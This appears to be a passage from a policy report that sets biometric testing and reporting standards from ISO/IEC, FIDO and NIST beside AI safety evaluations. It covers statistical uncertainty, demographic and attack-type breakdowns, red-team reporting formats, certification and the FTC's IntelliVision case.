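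FIDO simulated a test with 245 subjects and 298,900 comparisons to see how many errors a product could make at different confidence levels. An error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would produce about 30 errors. For the upper confidence limit on the error rate to stay within one in 10,000, a product could make at most 27 errors at 68% confidence, 23 at 80% and 17 at 95%. The simulation distributed errors at random, so a product whose errors cluster would have to make fewer.

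FIDO's 80% confidence level is lenient compared with the 95% that most scientific papers use. FIDO explains that test results vary by chance, so vendors build products that are much better than the error limit to avoid failing, and its requirements allow for this. Its simulation also shows that a product that just passes at 80% confidence has an average error rate of about one in 13,000, which is better than the limit.

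This reasoning is less convincing for an AI developer that runs its own tests. At 80% confidence, a product exactly at the limit has about a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. With five independent tries, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A biometric vendor has to pay a laboratory for each test, but an AI developer can cheaply rerun an automated one. A rule that used FIDO's confidence level would therefore need to require developers to report every run, including failed ones.

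### Reporting the uncertainty

Two clauses in Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795 require testers to estimate the uncertainty of their results, but the table of report contents lists this estimate as optional. A tester can therefore calculate an interval, leave it out of the report and still conform.

An AI reporting rule could easily close this gap by requiring the interval and the method used to calculate it. It should also require the number of prompts, and the number of attempts and failures for each prompt. A reader who knows only that 20 of 1,000 attempts failed can't tell whether the standard error is 0.4 or 1.4 percentage points. Developers can publish these counts without the prompts, so reporting them wouldn't reveal anything hazardous.

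Current model reports can be hard to interpret even when they include a count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the Rule of 3. The paper also notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain its rounding. Two failures in 500 trials, for example, round to 0%. Because the paper examined only one result per developer, it can't show how common these problems are.

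### One benchmark or all similar questions?

The correct interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

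In the safeguard example, if two prompts always fail and the other 98 never do, rerunning the same prompts will give 2% again, so the result on that benchmark has almost no uncertainty. But another 100 prompts of the same kind might include none that fail, or five. The standard error of 1.4 points describes this wider uncertainty. A safety report should normally give the wider interval, because attackers don't restrict themselves to the test prompts.

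Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which contains exam questions in several languages. They compared simple averages with a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In a basic version, the chance P that a language model answers a question correctly follows this equation:

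ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger collection and estimates how much their difficulty varies.

NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, gives results for GPQA-Diamond. The methods produced similar accuracy figures but different intervals. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times narrowed those intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark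 itself but not on the wider class of questions. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model beat a rival's on the test without good evidence that it would do so on new questions.

The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical arguments. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a tester who wants a balanced mix of easy and hard questions can't rely on those labels.

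These gains depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the tester can check. The methods that produce them may not suit safety tests with very few failures, because such tests provide little information about which prompts are difficult for the safeguard. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two other methods, for questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage. Miller's method, from a report for Anthropic, corrects the variance for the grouping, while HiBayES models the groups directly. A reporting rule need not prescribe one of these methods if it requires developers to state which kind of accuracy they estimated and what they assumed.

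### Biased samples and rare failures

All these intervals measure only random variation, not bias in the choice of people or prompts, which is why the test group should resemble the people who will use the system. ISO/IEC notes that such bias persists however large the test is, and that beyond a certain size it matters more than random error. A developer could send a million English prompts to a safeguard and get a very narrow interval, but the figure might be badly wrong for attackers who write in Welsh.

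ISO/IEC suggests checking whether under-represented groups have different error rates, and repeating part of the test under other conditions. An AI tester could ask a second team to write a smaller set of prompts without seeing the first set. If the two sets gave very different failure rates, the interval calculated from the larger set would be misleadingly narrow.

Even a perfectly representative test may be too small to find rare, severe failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no failures. By the Rule of 3, this supports an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. If users sent a million similar requests a month, up to 1,500 failures a month would be consistent with that result.

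Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million trials would take three million trials without one. At a minute each, grading them would take an expert 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general form of this limit. For any fixed scoring rule and maximum number of roughly independent trials, there is a failure rate below which a test without failures provides no useful evidence of safety. Using more varied prompts doesn't remove the limit. A stricter scoring rule that counts borderline answers as failures can help, because these answers are more common, but the tester then measures a broader and usually less serious kind of failure.

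Another option is to extrapolate from more common events. A separate ISO/IEC standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models*, describes how to estimate very low false match rates by fitting a curve to the highest scores from non-mated comparisons. This is possible because a matcher scores every comparison, so the tester can learn from near misses. If a grader marks AI responses only as safe or harmful, the tester has no near misses to use.

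*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* measures rare failures by making them more common. It takes a model that has had further training and reverses the effect of that training on the model's word probabilities until failures are frequent enough to count. It then uses those failures to estimate the rate in the model of interest. The method needs access to the model's word probabilities, and its estimate depends on the failure rate changing predictably between the altered model and the model of interest. A developer that reports such an estimate should also report the upper limit from direct testing, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

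## Reporting results by group of people and by type of attack

Even a very large test can mislead if the tester reports only an average, because most of the errors may affect one group of people or come from one kind of attack. ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers differences in performance between groups of people, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks on the sensor.

### A police search tool with a near-perfect score

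British police search a national database of custody photographs with a face recognition product made by Cognitec. Trained operators in all police forces use it, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the product with photographs of 401 people and a database of about 180,000 images. The product ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database.

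The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. In these searches, any candidate who scores above the decision threshold is a false match. At a threshold of 0.8, the results differed greatly between groups:

| Person in the search photograph | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men only | 0.4% |
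| Black women only | 9.9% |

The overall rate, estimated from the separate figures for men and women, was about 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was nearly four times as high. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would also have hidden that nearly all the false matches for Black people came from searches for women.

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the product missed 2% of the Asian people who were in the database, 9% of the white people and 13% of the Black people. Finding no false matches is also weaker evidence for small groups. If the 60 Black women in the test accounted for about 590 of the searches, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of, at best, 0.5% on their false match rate.

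A breakdown is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

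### How Part 10 defines groups

ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds of demographic variable in Part 10. Categorical variables, such as gender and ethnicity, have a limited number of values. Continuous variables, such as age and skin lightness, can take any value within a range, and the tester may divide them into bands. Intersectional variables combine categories, such as ethnicity and gender in "Black women".

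The tester should record a person's group when taking the photograph, not guess it from the photograph afterwards. Lens distortion, for example, could change both the apparent width of a face and its comparison score. If the tester assigned people to groups by face width, the effect of the distortion would look like a difference between groups. For sex, Part 10 accepts only self-report or DNA analysis.

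Before the test, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the error rates to compare, the size of difference the test should detect and how many people the test needs. This makes it harder to choose groups afterwards that make the results look good. The measures include failures to enrol and to acquire a sample, recognition errors, shifts in comparison scores and processing time. Part 10 also sets requirements for reporting the test population, the threshold policy and the uncertainty.

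The tester can express the gap between two groups' error rates as a difference or a ratio. If one group has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 10% and another has 20%, the gap is 10 percentage points or a factor of two. With rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, the factor is still two, but the difference is only one extra error in 10,000 attempts. A report that gives the rates themselves lets readers calculate both. Part 10 sets no limit on acceptable differences and leaves that decision to regulators and buyers.

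### One threshold for everyone

Most biometric systems apply the same threshold to everyone, so the tester should too. Suppose a gate's threshold gives groups A and B the same false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%, but a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01% for A and 0.2% for B. To compare the groups at the same FMR, a researcher raises the threshold for B until its FMR is also 0.01%. B's FNMR is now 3%, so the researcher reports that the gate wrongly rejects people in group B three times as often. With the threshold it actually uses, the gate wrongly rejects both groups equally often. The actual problem is that impostors pass as members of group B 20 times as often as they pass as members of group A.

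*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found this mistake in most academic studies and recommends reporting both error rates for each group at the system's fixed threshold.

The same rule would also work for AI safeguards. If a developer uses one classifier threshold for all languages, its report should give the miss rate and the benign-refusal rate for each language at that threshold. If it uses different thresholds, the report should give each threshold.

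### What NIST found in 2019 and what it reports now

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data mattered. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

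The difference in false positives between groups depended heavily on the algorithm. Some very accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference, so the 2019 results don't support the claim that all face recognition is equally biased.

NIST published a follow-up report in 2022. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* described the draft as showing that bias had decreased, but by an amount that was hard to measure. Part of the difficulty is choosing a summary. Suppose three groups each have one false match per million comparisons and a fourth has 100:

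| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst rate divided by best rate | 100 |
| Worst rate divided by the geometric mean | 32 |
| Worst rate divided by the ordinary average | 3.9 |

The ordinary average makes the gap look small because the worst group raises that average. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives all three measures for each algorithm, along with the best and worst FMR among 50 groups defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes. NIST last updated this table in March 2025.

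The false match rate (FMR) still differs widely between groups in at least some recent algorithms. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June presentation, reports results for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm at a fixed threshold. For pairs from the same country, the FMR ranged from about one in 24,000 in Eastern Europe to one in 1,550 in West Africa. Both rates are higher than the overall rate of about one in 33,000 that NIST set the threshold to produce. Pairs of men from different regions rarely produced false matches, so including them makes the overall rate lower than the rate for an impostor using the passport of someone similar.

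### The 25% rule

The US government's digital identity rules set the kind of limit that Part 10 leaves to regulators. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* limit each demographic group's error rate to 25% above the overall rate. In NIST's example, the overall false non-match rate is 0.006, so the limit for each group is 0.0075, and the overall false match rate is 0.0001, so the limit is 0.000125. The system must use the same threshold for everyone, and the demographic categories must include sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance.

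The limit is very strict compared with the differences NIST has measured, especially in false matches. It is also hard to check. In a test with 1,000 people from one group, an FNMR of 0.006 would produce six errors on average and an FNMR of 0.0075 would produce seven or eight, and chance alone often causes a larger difference than that.

A standard formula gives the number of independent trials, n, needed to detect that a group's error rate p₁ is worse than a known overall rate p₀:

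n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants give the test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Overall rate | Group's rate | Independent trials needed in the group |
|---|---|---|
| FNMR 0.006 | 0.0075 (25% worse) | about 17,700 |
| FNMR 0.006 | 0.012 (twice as bad) | about 1,300 |
| FMR 0.0001 | 0.000125 (25% worse) | about 1.07 million |

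For the FNMR, this means about 17,700 people in each group if each person makes one attempt. Comparing about 1,460 people with one another would produce enough pairs for the FMR, but the pairs wouldn't be independent, so the tester would need more people. A test on stored government photographs can include this many people, but a laboratory that recruits a few hundred volunteers can't.

The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A small test could miss a real difference between groups, so on that criterion alone, a tester could make a system look fairer by testing fewer people. Part 10 offers some protection by requiring the tester to state in advance what size of difference the test should detect. Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If a tester checks 50 groups at the 5% level, two or three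 will look worse by chance even when the system treats them all equally.

The rule is also more lenient towards differences that affect large groups, because the overall rate includes the group itself. If a group makes up half the population, its error rate can be 67% higher than everyone else's before it exceeds the overall rate by 25%. A group that makes up more than 80% of the population can never break the limit.

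The rule can also reject a safer system. It fails a matcher with an FMR of one in a million overall and one in 100,000 for its worst group, but passes one with an FMR of one in 10,000 for everyone. An absolute limit for every group would handle this case better. For AI, a ratio might suit refusals of benign requests, where the main concern is equal service. For dangerous failures, a separate maximum for each type of harm makes more sense, because a failure rate that is tolerable for spam could be far too high for help with a biological weapon.

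### Why each type of attack has its own rate

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795 excludes deliberate deception, so even a complete demographic breakdown doesn't show how a system handles a mask. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers such attacks, called presentation attacks. It groups the objects used in them into species by production method, regardless of whose features they copy, so paper masks of 15 different faces made the same way belong to one species.

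ISO/IEC gives an example with ten types of attack, called species, each presented 100 times. System 1 detects 90% of the attacks and System 2 detects 85%, so System 1 has the better average. But System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, while System 2 detects 85% of each. An attacker who learns about the tenth species can fool System 1 every time. If the operator can prevent the use of that species by some other means, System 1 is better. The average alone isn't enough to choose between them.

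System 2 is hardly secure either. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could try five times would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of getting past its detector at least once.

The standard therefore requires testers to evaluate each species separately. One of its main measures is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks with one species in which the whole system accepts the attacker as somebody else. A related measure is the rate for the most successful species that an attacker with a given level of skill and resources could use.

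### What an accept rate below 0.07 means

NIST's identity rules require an IAPAR below 0.07 when a service collects biometrics remotely. In a test of 100 attacks with one species of attack instrument, the system could accept at most six. Real attackers may succeed at a different rate, because they may use other methods or make better masks than the laboratory did.

A FIDO Alliance test applies such a limit to each species. The laboratory chooses 14 species, makes one object per species for each of 15 people, and presents each object ten times. To meet the 7% limit, the system may accept at most ten of the 150 attacks from each species. A product that stopped every attack from 13 species but accepted 11 from the last would fail, although its average accept rate would be 0.5%.

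Ten successes in 150 attacks give a fairly uncertain estimate of the true success rate. Even if all the attacks were independent, that rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

FIDO also groups species by how difficult the attack is:

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Example for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less than a day | Layperson | Standard | Printed photograph |
| B | Less than seven days | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask |
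| C | More than seven days | Expert | Specialised or custom-made | Silicone mask |

The test uses six species (types of attack object) from level A and eight from level B, so the certificate doesn't cover level C. The laboratory must report how experienced its attackers were, how much effort each species took to make, and what the testers knew about the system's defences. These details matter because, as ISO/IEC warns, a different tester may get a higher or lower rate with the same species.

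The presentation attack standard covers only attacks at the sensor. A different NIST requirement covers forged video fed directly into the software. The identity service must test its detection software on both forged and genuine media, and record which kinds of forgery it tested and how often the software missed each one. It must give this record on request to organisations that rely on its checks.

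### Breakdowns for AI evaluations

The two biometric standards suggest different ways to report AI results, depending on whether a person can choose the category. People can't easily change their native language or profession to get better service from a chatbot, but an attacker can pick whichever language or type of request works best.

Suppose a safeguard fails on 2 of 900 harmful requests in English and 18 of 100 in Swahili. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but its failure rate in Swahili is 18%. The higher rate matters even if few customers speak Swahili, because an attacker can use translation software. For harmful requests, the report should highlight the worst category, as a biometric tester would with attack species. For benign requests, it should compare each language group with the others, because a Swahili-speaking nurse who gets too many refusals has no good alternative.

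A mandatory report could reasonably break down safeguard results by type of harm and language, and refusals of harmless requests by language and user group. Testers shouldn't infer a user's group from the wording of a prompt, for much the same reason that Part 10 discourages guessing ethnicity from a face. A prompt full of medical terms may come from a doctor, a student or a novelist. Testers can instead recruit people from each group and ask them to write the requests they would normally make.

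The size of the test limits how many categories can be reported usefully. If a developer divides 400 harmful prompts equally among ten types of harm, each type has only 40. Even if the safeguard never fails in testing, the Rule of 3 gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure rate for each type. Benign requests are easier to collect in large numbers, but checking the 25% rule at an overall refusal rate of 0.1% would still take about 107,000 independent requests per group. A regulator should choose a short list of categories and a minimum number of prompts for each. If developers could choose the categories after seeing the results, they could hide a weak result by merging that category with several stronger ones.

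### Reporting red-teaming by class of attack

For red-teaming, the report should give a separate result for each broad class of attack and describe the attackers. This invented example shows a possible format:

| Class of attack | Attackers and time | Access | Serious successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Novices, one day | Public product | 0 of 300 |
| Known methods, unchanged | Novices, one day | Public product | 3 of 300 |
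| Methods adapted to this product | Experts, four weeks | Public product and a description of its safeguards | 60 of 300 |

The overall success rate is 7%. If the tester added 2,100 plain requests and the safeguard stopped them all, the rate would fall to 2.1%, although the product would be no harder for an expert to misuse.

Access needs its own column because it varies more in AI tests than in FIDO's. FIDO leaves access and inside knowledge out of its levels because it assumes that attackers can buy the product and study it at home. An AI red team may have only a public account, or it may know the safeguards in detail and be allowed to continue after the company would normally have banned the account. The report should also state how many attempts the team made and whether the developer had seen the attack methods beforehand.

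The rules for withheld material would cover the attack methods. But even naming a broad class of attack can point attackers towards a weakness, so a developer may need to fix a serious fault before publishing the result for that class.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A second biometric laboratory can follow the same recipe and make roughly the same mask. FIDO's secretariat checks that different laboratories use reasonably equivalent species. But no list of species is complete. ISO/IEC points out that small changes in materials and manufacture could define tens of thousands of fingerprint species, and that results from one set may not apply to another. Biometric testers also adapt to the defence to some extent, since FIDO requires them to tailor four of the eight level B species to the product's technology.

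Attacks on AI systems change faster than the masks used to fool biometric systems because they consist mostly of text or software. An attacker can alter one in seconds, see how the system responds and try again, while a mask-maker has to build a new mask. Deciding when an altered attack belongs to a new class is also harder. Training a safeguard on known attacks may not stop close variants, just as training it on known test requests may not.

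A success rate on a fixed list of attacks is most useful for checking whether an update has made a product worse. AI testers can easily store attacks and rerun them on a new version, whereas biometric testers often can't, because a stored recording may lack the signals that a new sensor needs. For attacks adapted to the product, the time each skilled team took to achieve its first serious success would be more informative. If a team stopped after 300 hours without one, testers should report that and avoid calling the product secure.

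The difficulty rating of an attack can also become outdated. In the 2022 version of its rules, FIDO placed deepfake videos made from a single photograph in level C, the most difficult, and said it expected ratings to change as knowledge spread. Some biometric evaluators rate how hard an attack is to discover separately from how hard it is to carry out, but FIDO combines the two for simplicity. An AI report should keep them separate, because experts might need four weeks to discover a method that a novice could repeat in ten minutes once someone had published it. The report should date both ratings, and the developer should revise them when the method becomes public.

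## How a voluntary biometric standard became a public reporting duty

The voluntary ISO/IEC biometric standards become mandatory for a company when a body with power over it, such as a large customer or a certifier, writes them into its own rules. The clearest example is the US government's digital identity guidelines, which since July 2025 have required certain identity services to have their biometric software tested under ISO/IEC 19795 and to publish the results.

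### The duties in the US identity rules

The duties are in NIST Special Publication 800-63A-4, which covers identity proofing, the checks a service makes before it accepts that an applicant is a particular real person. A service might ask the applicant to photograph a driving licence and take a selfie, and then compare the two faces. If it uses biometrics in this way, NIST requires it to:

1. have independent bodies, such as accredited laboratories or research institutions, periodically test its recognition and attack-detection algorithms
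2. assess the technology in conditions close to real use, with similar users and devices
3. achieve a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1 in 100 or better
4. keep every demographic group's error rates within the 25% limit
5. ensure that all performance tests conform to Parts 1 and 10 of ISO/IEC 19795
6. make the results public, in full or as a summary

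The independent testing, the error limits and the publication are NIST's additions to the ISO/IEC rules.

The rules bind identity services that work for federal agencies. A company that only sells a matching algorithm has no direct duty under them, although its customers will probably ask it for test results. The rules don't cover a shop that uses face recognition to spot thieves.

A separate limit applies to services that search a whole database, for example to catch someone opening a second account under another name. At most 1 search in 1,000 may wrongly return another person, and the test database must be at least 90% as large as the real one. Size matters because false matches become more likely as the database grows. A matcher with an FMR of one in 10 million would just meet the limit on a database of 10,000 people, but on a database of 10 million, about 63% of its searches would return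 a false match.

NIST doesn't treat every check this strictly:

| What the service tests | Who tests it | Error limit | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or fingerprint matching | An independent body | FMR 1 in 10,000, FNMR 1 in 100 | The public, possibly as a summary |
| Automated checks of identity documents | The service (NIST recommends an independent test) | 10% of false documents accepted, 10% of genuine ones rejected | The public |
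| Detection of forged images and video | The service | None | Organisations that rely on the service, on request |

The strictest duties apply where the measurement methods are oldest. Most AI safety tests resemble forgery detection, where attacks change quickly and there is no agreed error limit.

### What a public summary can leave out

NIST accepts a summary if it shows performance against the required measures and across the tested demographic groups. The summary can omit details that a full ISO/IEC report includes, such as the number of test subjects, the algorithm version or the decision threshold.

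NIST also sets its error limits without a minimum test size or a confidence level. Suppose a laboratory compares 1,000 independent pairs of faces from different people and finds no false matches. By the Rule of 3, the test only supports a claim that the FMR is at most 0.3%, which is 30 times the limit. The service could still publish an FMR of zero, and its summary need not include the uncertainty.

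The FNMR limit also doesn't count failures to acquire a usable picture. A full ISO/IEC report has to give the rate of these failures, but a summary limited to NIST's measures could omit it.

NIST also doesn't define "periodically". A service must have a policy for telling its customers when it changes a biometric algorithm, but NIST only recommends internal tests that follow the algorithm's update schedule. So the published figures could describe an algorithm that the service has since replaced.

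NIST could fix most of this with a short template with fields for the product version, test date, threshold, number of people tested, error counts and failure rates. None of these would expose anyone's biometric data.

### Who checks compliance

NIST writes the guidelines but leaves certification to others. One certifier, the Kantara Initiative, published its criteria for the identity-proofing volume in March 2026, about eight months after the guidelines came out. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the criteria restate NIST's requirements in a form an assessor can check. Services already certified under the previous revision can wait until their next three-yearly assessment. A service that passed in early 2026 might not be assessed under the new rules until early 2029, so a valid certificate does not yet show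 that a service has published its results.

Laboratories also need time to prepare. Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* reports that the laboratory BixeLab gained accreditation for Part 10 in early 2025 through a NIST programme. BixeLab is one of only a few laboratories in the world that the programme has accredited for biometric testing, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources*. A duty to use independent testers can create a queue when there are so few.

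In November 2025, the face verification company iProov (2025) announced that it was the first and only vendor to meet the new biometric verification requirements. It cited a laboratory test against injected video, a FIDO certificate for face verification, and certifications for accessibility, privacy and cybersecurity. The FIDO certificate alone doesn't show that iProov meets NIST's matching limits, because even FIDO's higher level for face verification allows a false accept rate of 1 in 3,000 and a false reject rate of at least 5%. iProov may have other results that meet the limits, but a reader needs the two error rates and the details of the test to check. A vendor's announcement also doesn't fulfil the identity service's duty to publish.

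### FIDO's levels and pass marks

FIDO certification is voluntary, although FIDO requires a certified biometric component in its more secure sign-in devices if they use biometrics. The FIDO Alliance has four levels for these components:

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum test subjects | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept limit | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
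| False reject limit | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Attack success limit, per species | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Vendor's own claim of 0.01% false accepts | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |

The number in each level's name indicates resistance to attacks, and the plus sign indicates a larger test of ordinary errors. The laboratory tests a Level 1+ product against a false accept limit 100 times stricter than the limit for Level 2, so Level 2 is not better in every respect.

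The false accept limits are close to the lowest that each test can support. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, and by the Rule of 3, 300 pairs without an error support a limit of 1%. For face verification, FIDO's higher level uses 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs. At FIDO's 80% confidence level, an error-free result supports a limit of about 1 in 3,075, and the pass mark is 1 in 3,000. The cost of testing seems to have shaped these limits at least as much as the harm a false accept could do. AI regulators will be tempted to set limits the same way for rare, severe failures, which are the most expensive to test for.

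FIDO's measurement rules are stricter than NIST's in some ways. The upper end of the confidence interval must meet the limit, not just the observed rate. People whose every attempt fails to produce a usable sample count as false rejects, so a vendor can't use a quality check to exclude them from the results. The vendor chooses the decision threshold, but the laboratory must use the same one to measure false accepts and false rejects. Otherwise a vendor could use a strict threshold to keep impostors out and a lenient one to let genuine users in.

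Vendors can also pay for an optional demographic evaluation with at least 245 subjects. It requires a false reject rate below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. It doesn't cover false accepts, even though Grother and colleagues found much larger demographic differences in false matches than in false non-matches. A product could therefore pass while accepting impostors far more often in one group than in another.

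### Who may test for FIDO

A vendor chooses and hires a laboratory from FIDO's accredited list. The laboratory must comply with ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, and show that it can test biometrics. FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* also requires the laboratory's biometric testers to take training and pass an exam.

Under its 2019 laboratory policy, the FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to renew their accreditation every three years. A vendor may not own a laboratory without FIDO's prior agreement, and a laboratory may not evaluate a product it helped design. Laboratories must also disclose what share of their revenue comes from each of their ten largest vendor customers. This disclosure is sensible because a laboratory that depends on one vendor has a reason to keep it happy.

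FIDO approves the test plan before the test and reviews the laboratory's report afterwards. The laboratory can't issue the certificate or announce that a product has passed. This separation makes it harder for vendors to shop for an easy pass, but they still have an incentive to try because they choose the laboratory.

### What FIDO publishes

The laboratory's full report is confidential. The FIDO Alliance issues a certificate that lists the product's name and version, the type of biometric, the test environment, the level and the attack success limit. The certificate does not include the measured false accept and false reject rates. FIDO also runs a metadata service, which websites can use to decide how far to trust a sign-in device. The service can list a component's level, its certified attack success rate, and the false accept and false reject rates that the vendor claims. Vendors don't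 have to submit data to it.

The error rates in the metadata are the vendor's own claims, but they are partly checked. The vendor must support them with test data, and the average false accept rate that the laboratory measures must be no higher than the claimed one. However, under FIDO's certification policy, laboratories are to treat vendors' claims as checklist items and not analyse them comprehensively.

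A small test is also a weak check on a vendor's claim. Suppose a vendor claims a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, and a laboratory tests the product with 3,000 comparisons between 25 people. One false accept would contradict the claim. But if the true rate were 1 in 3,000, more than three times the claimed rate, and the comparisons were independent, the product would still have a 37% chance of making no false accepts and passing.

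Vendors sometimes publicise their measured results. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint product had a false accept rate of 0%, against a limit of 1%, and a false reject rate of 3.6%, against a limit of 7%. These rates are more informative than a certificate, but they don't show how large the test was. If 25 people each made ten attempts, 3.6% would be nine rejections out of 250. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

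The public also doesn't learn which products failed, because FIDO keeps applications confidential and its own statistics don't name vendors.

### How the marks changed

FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the biometric requirements, from January 2025, as the active one. Its revision history shows how the limits moved:

| Date | False reject limit | Attack success limit |
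|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 drafts | 3% | 20% for most species, 50% for all |
| August 2020 | 5% | 7% |
| September 2021 | 5% | 15% or 7%, depending on the level |
| March 2022 | 7% or 5%, depending on the level | 15% or 7%, depending on the level |

In 2020 FIDO began allowing more false rejects and far fewer successful attacks. The two changes may be connected, because a stricter attack detector usually rejects more genuine users, but the revision history doesn't give FIDO's reasons. A government that changes a safety limit should publish its reasons, so outsiders can tell whether it has responded to new evidence or to companies struggling to pass.

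Frequent revision can also introduce mistakes. Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's requirements gives two limits for false accepts at Level 2, 1% in its main table and 1 in 10,000 in a later paragraph. The 1 in 10,000 limit was already in the text of version 3.0. FIDO has since corrected a similar error for false rejects but missed this one. The table must be right, because a test with 25 people is far too small to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update also reported a 1% limit for Elan's Level 2 product. In a law, a contradiction like this could let a company argue that it only had to meet the weaker limit.

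FIDO normally phases out an old version within six months of a new one becoming available, and can withdraw it immediately in an emergency. ISO/IEC took 15 years to replace the first edition of Part 1, published in 2006, and FIDO's laboratory accreditation page still cites that edition. NIST's guidelines name the second edition, published in 2021, so identity services will have to keep following it after the third appears, until NIST updates the guidelines. Naming an edition tells companies exactly what to do, but two organisations then have to act before an improved method becomes compulsory.

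### IntelliVision and false accuracy claims

Public test results can also help a government punish false advertising. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security products. The FTC challenged four of the company's claims:

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
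|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the 100 best algorithms in NIST's tests |
| No gender or racial bias | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| Photographs and video can't fool it | The company lacked adequate evidence |

The FTC could challenge the first two claims without running its own tests because IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC used the published results in its complaint. NIST's evaluations are voluntary, so a company that had never taken part would have been harder to catch.

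Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote in a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that unequal error rates are not the only possible meaning of bias. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word when it made its bias claim, he thought the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that calls a model "safe" without naming the harm, the test and the result.

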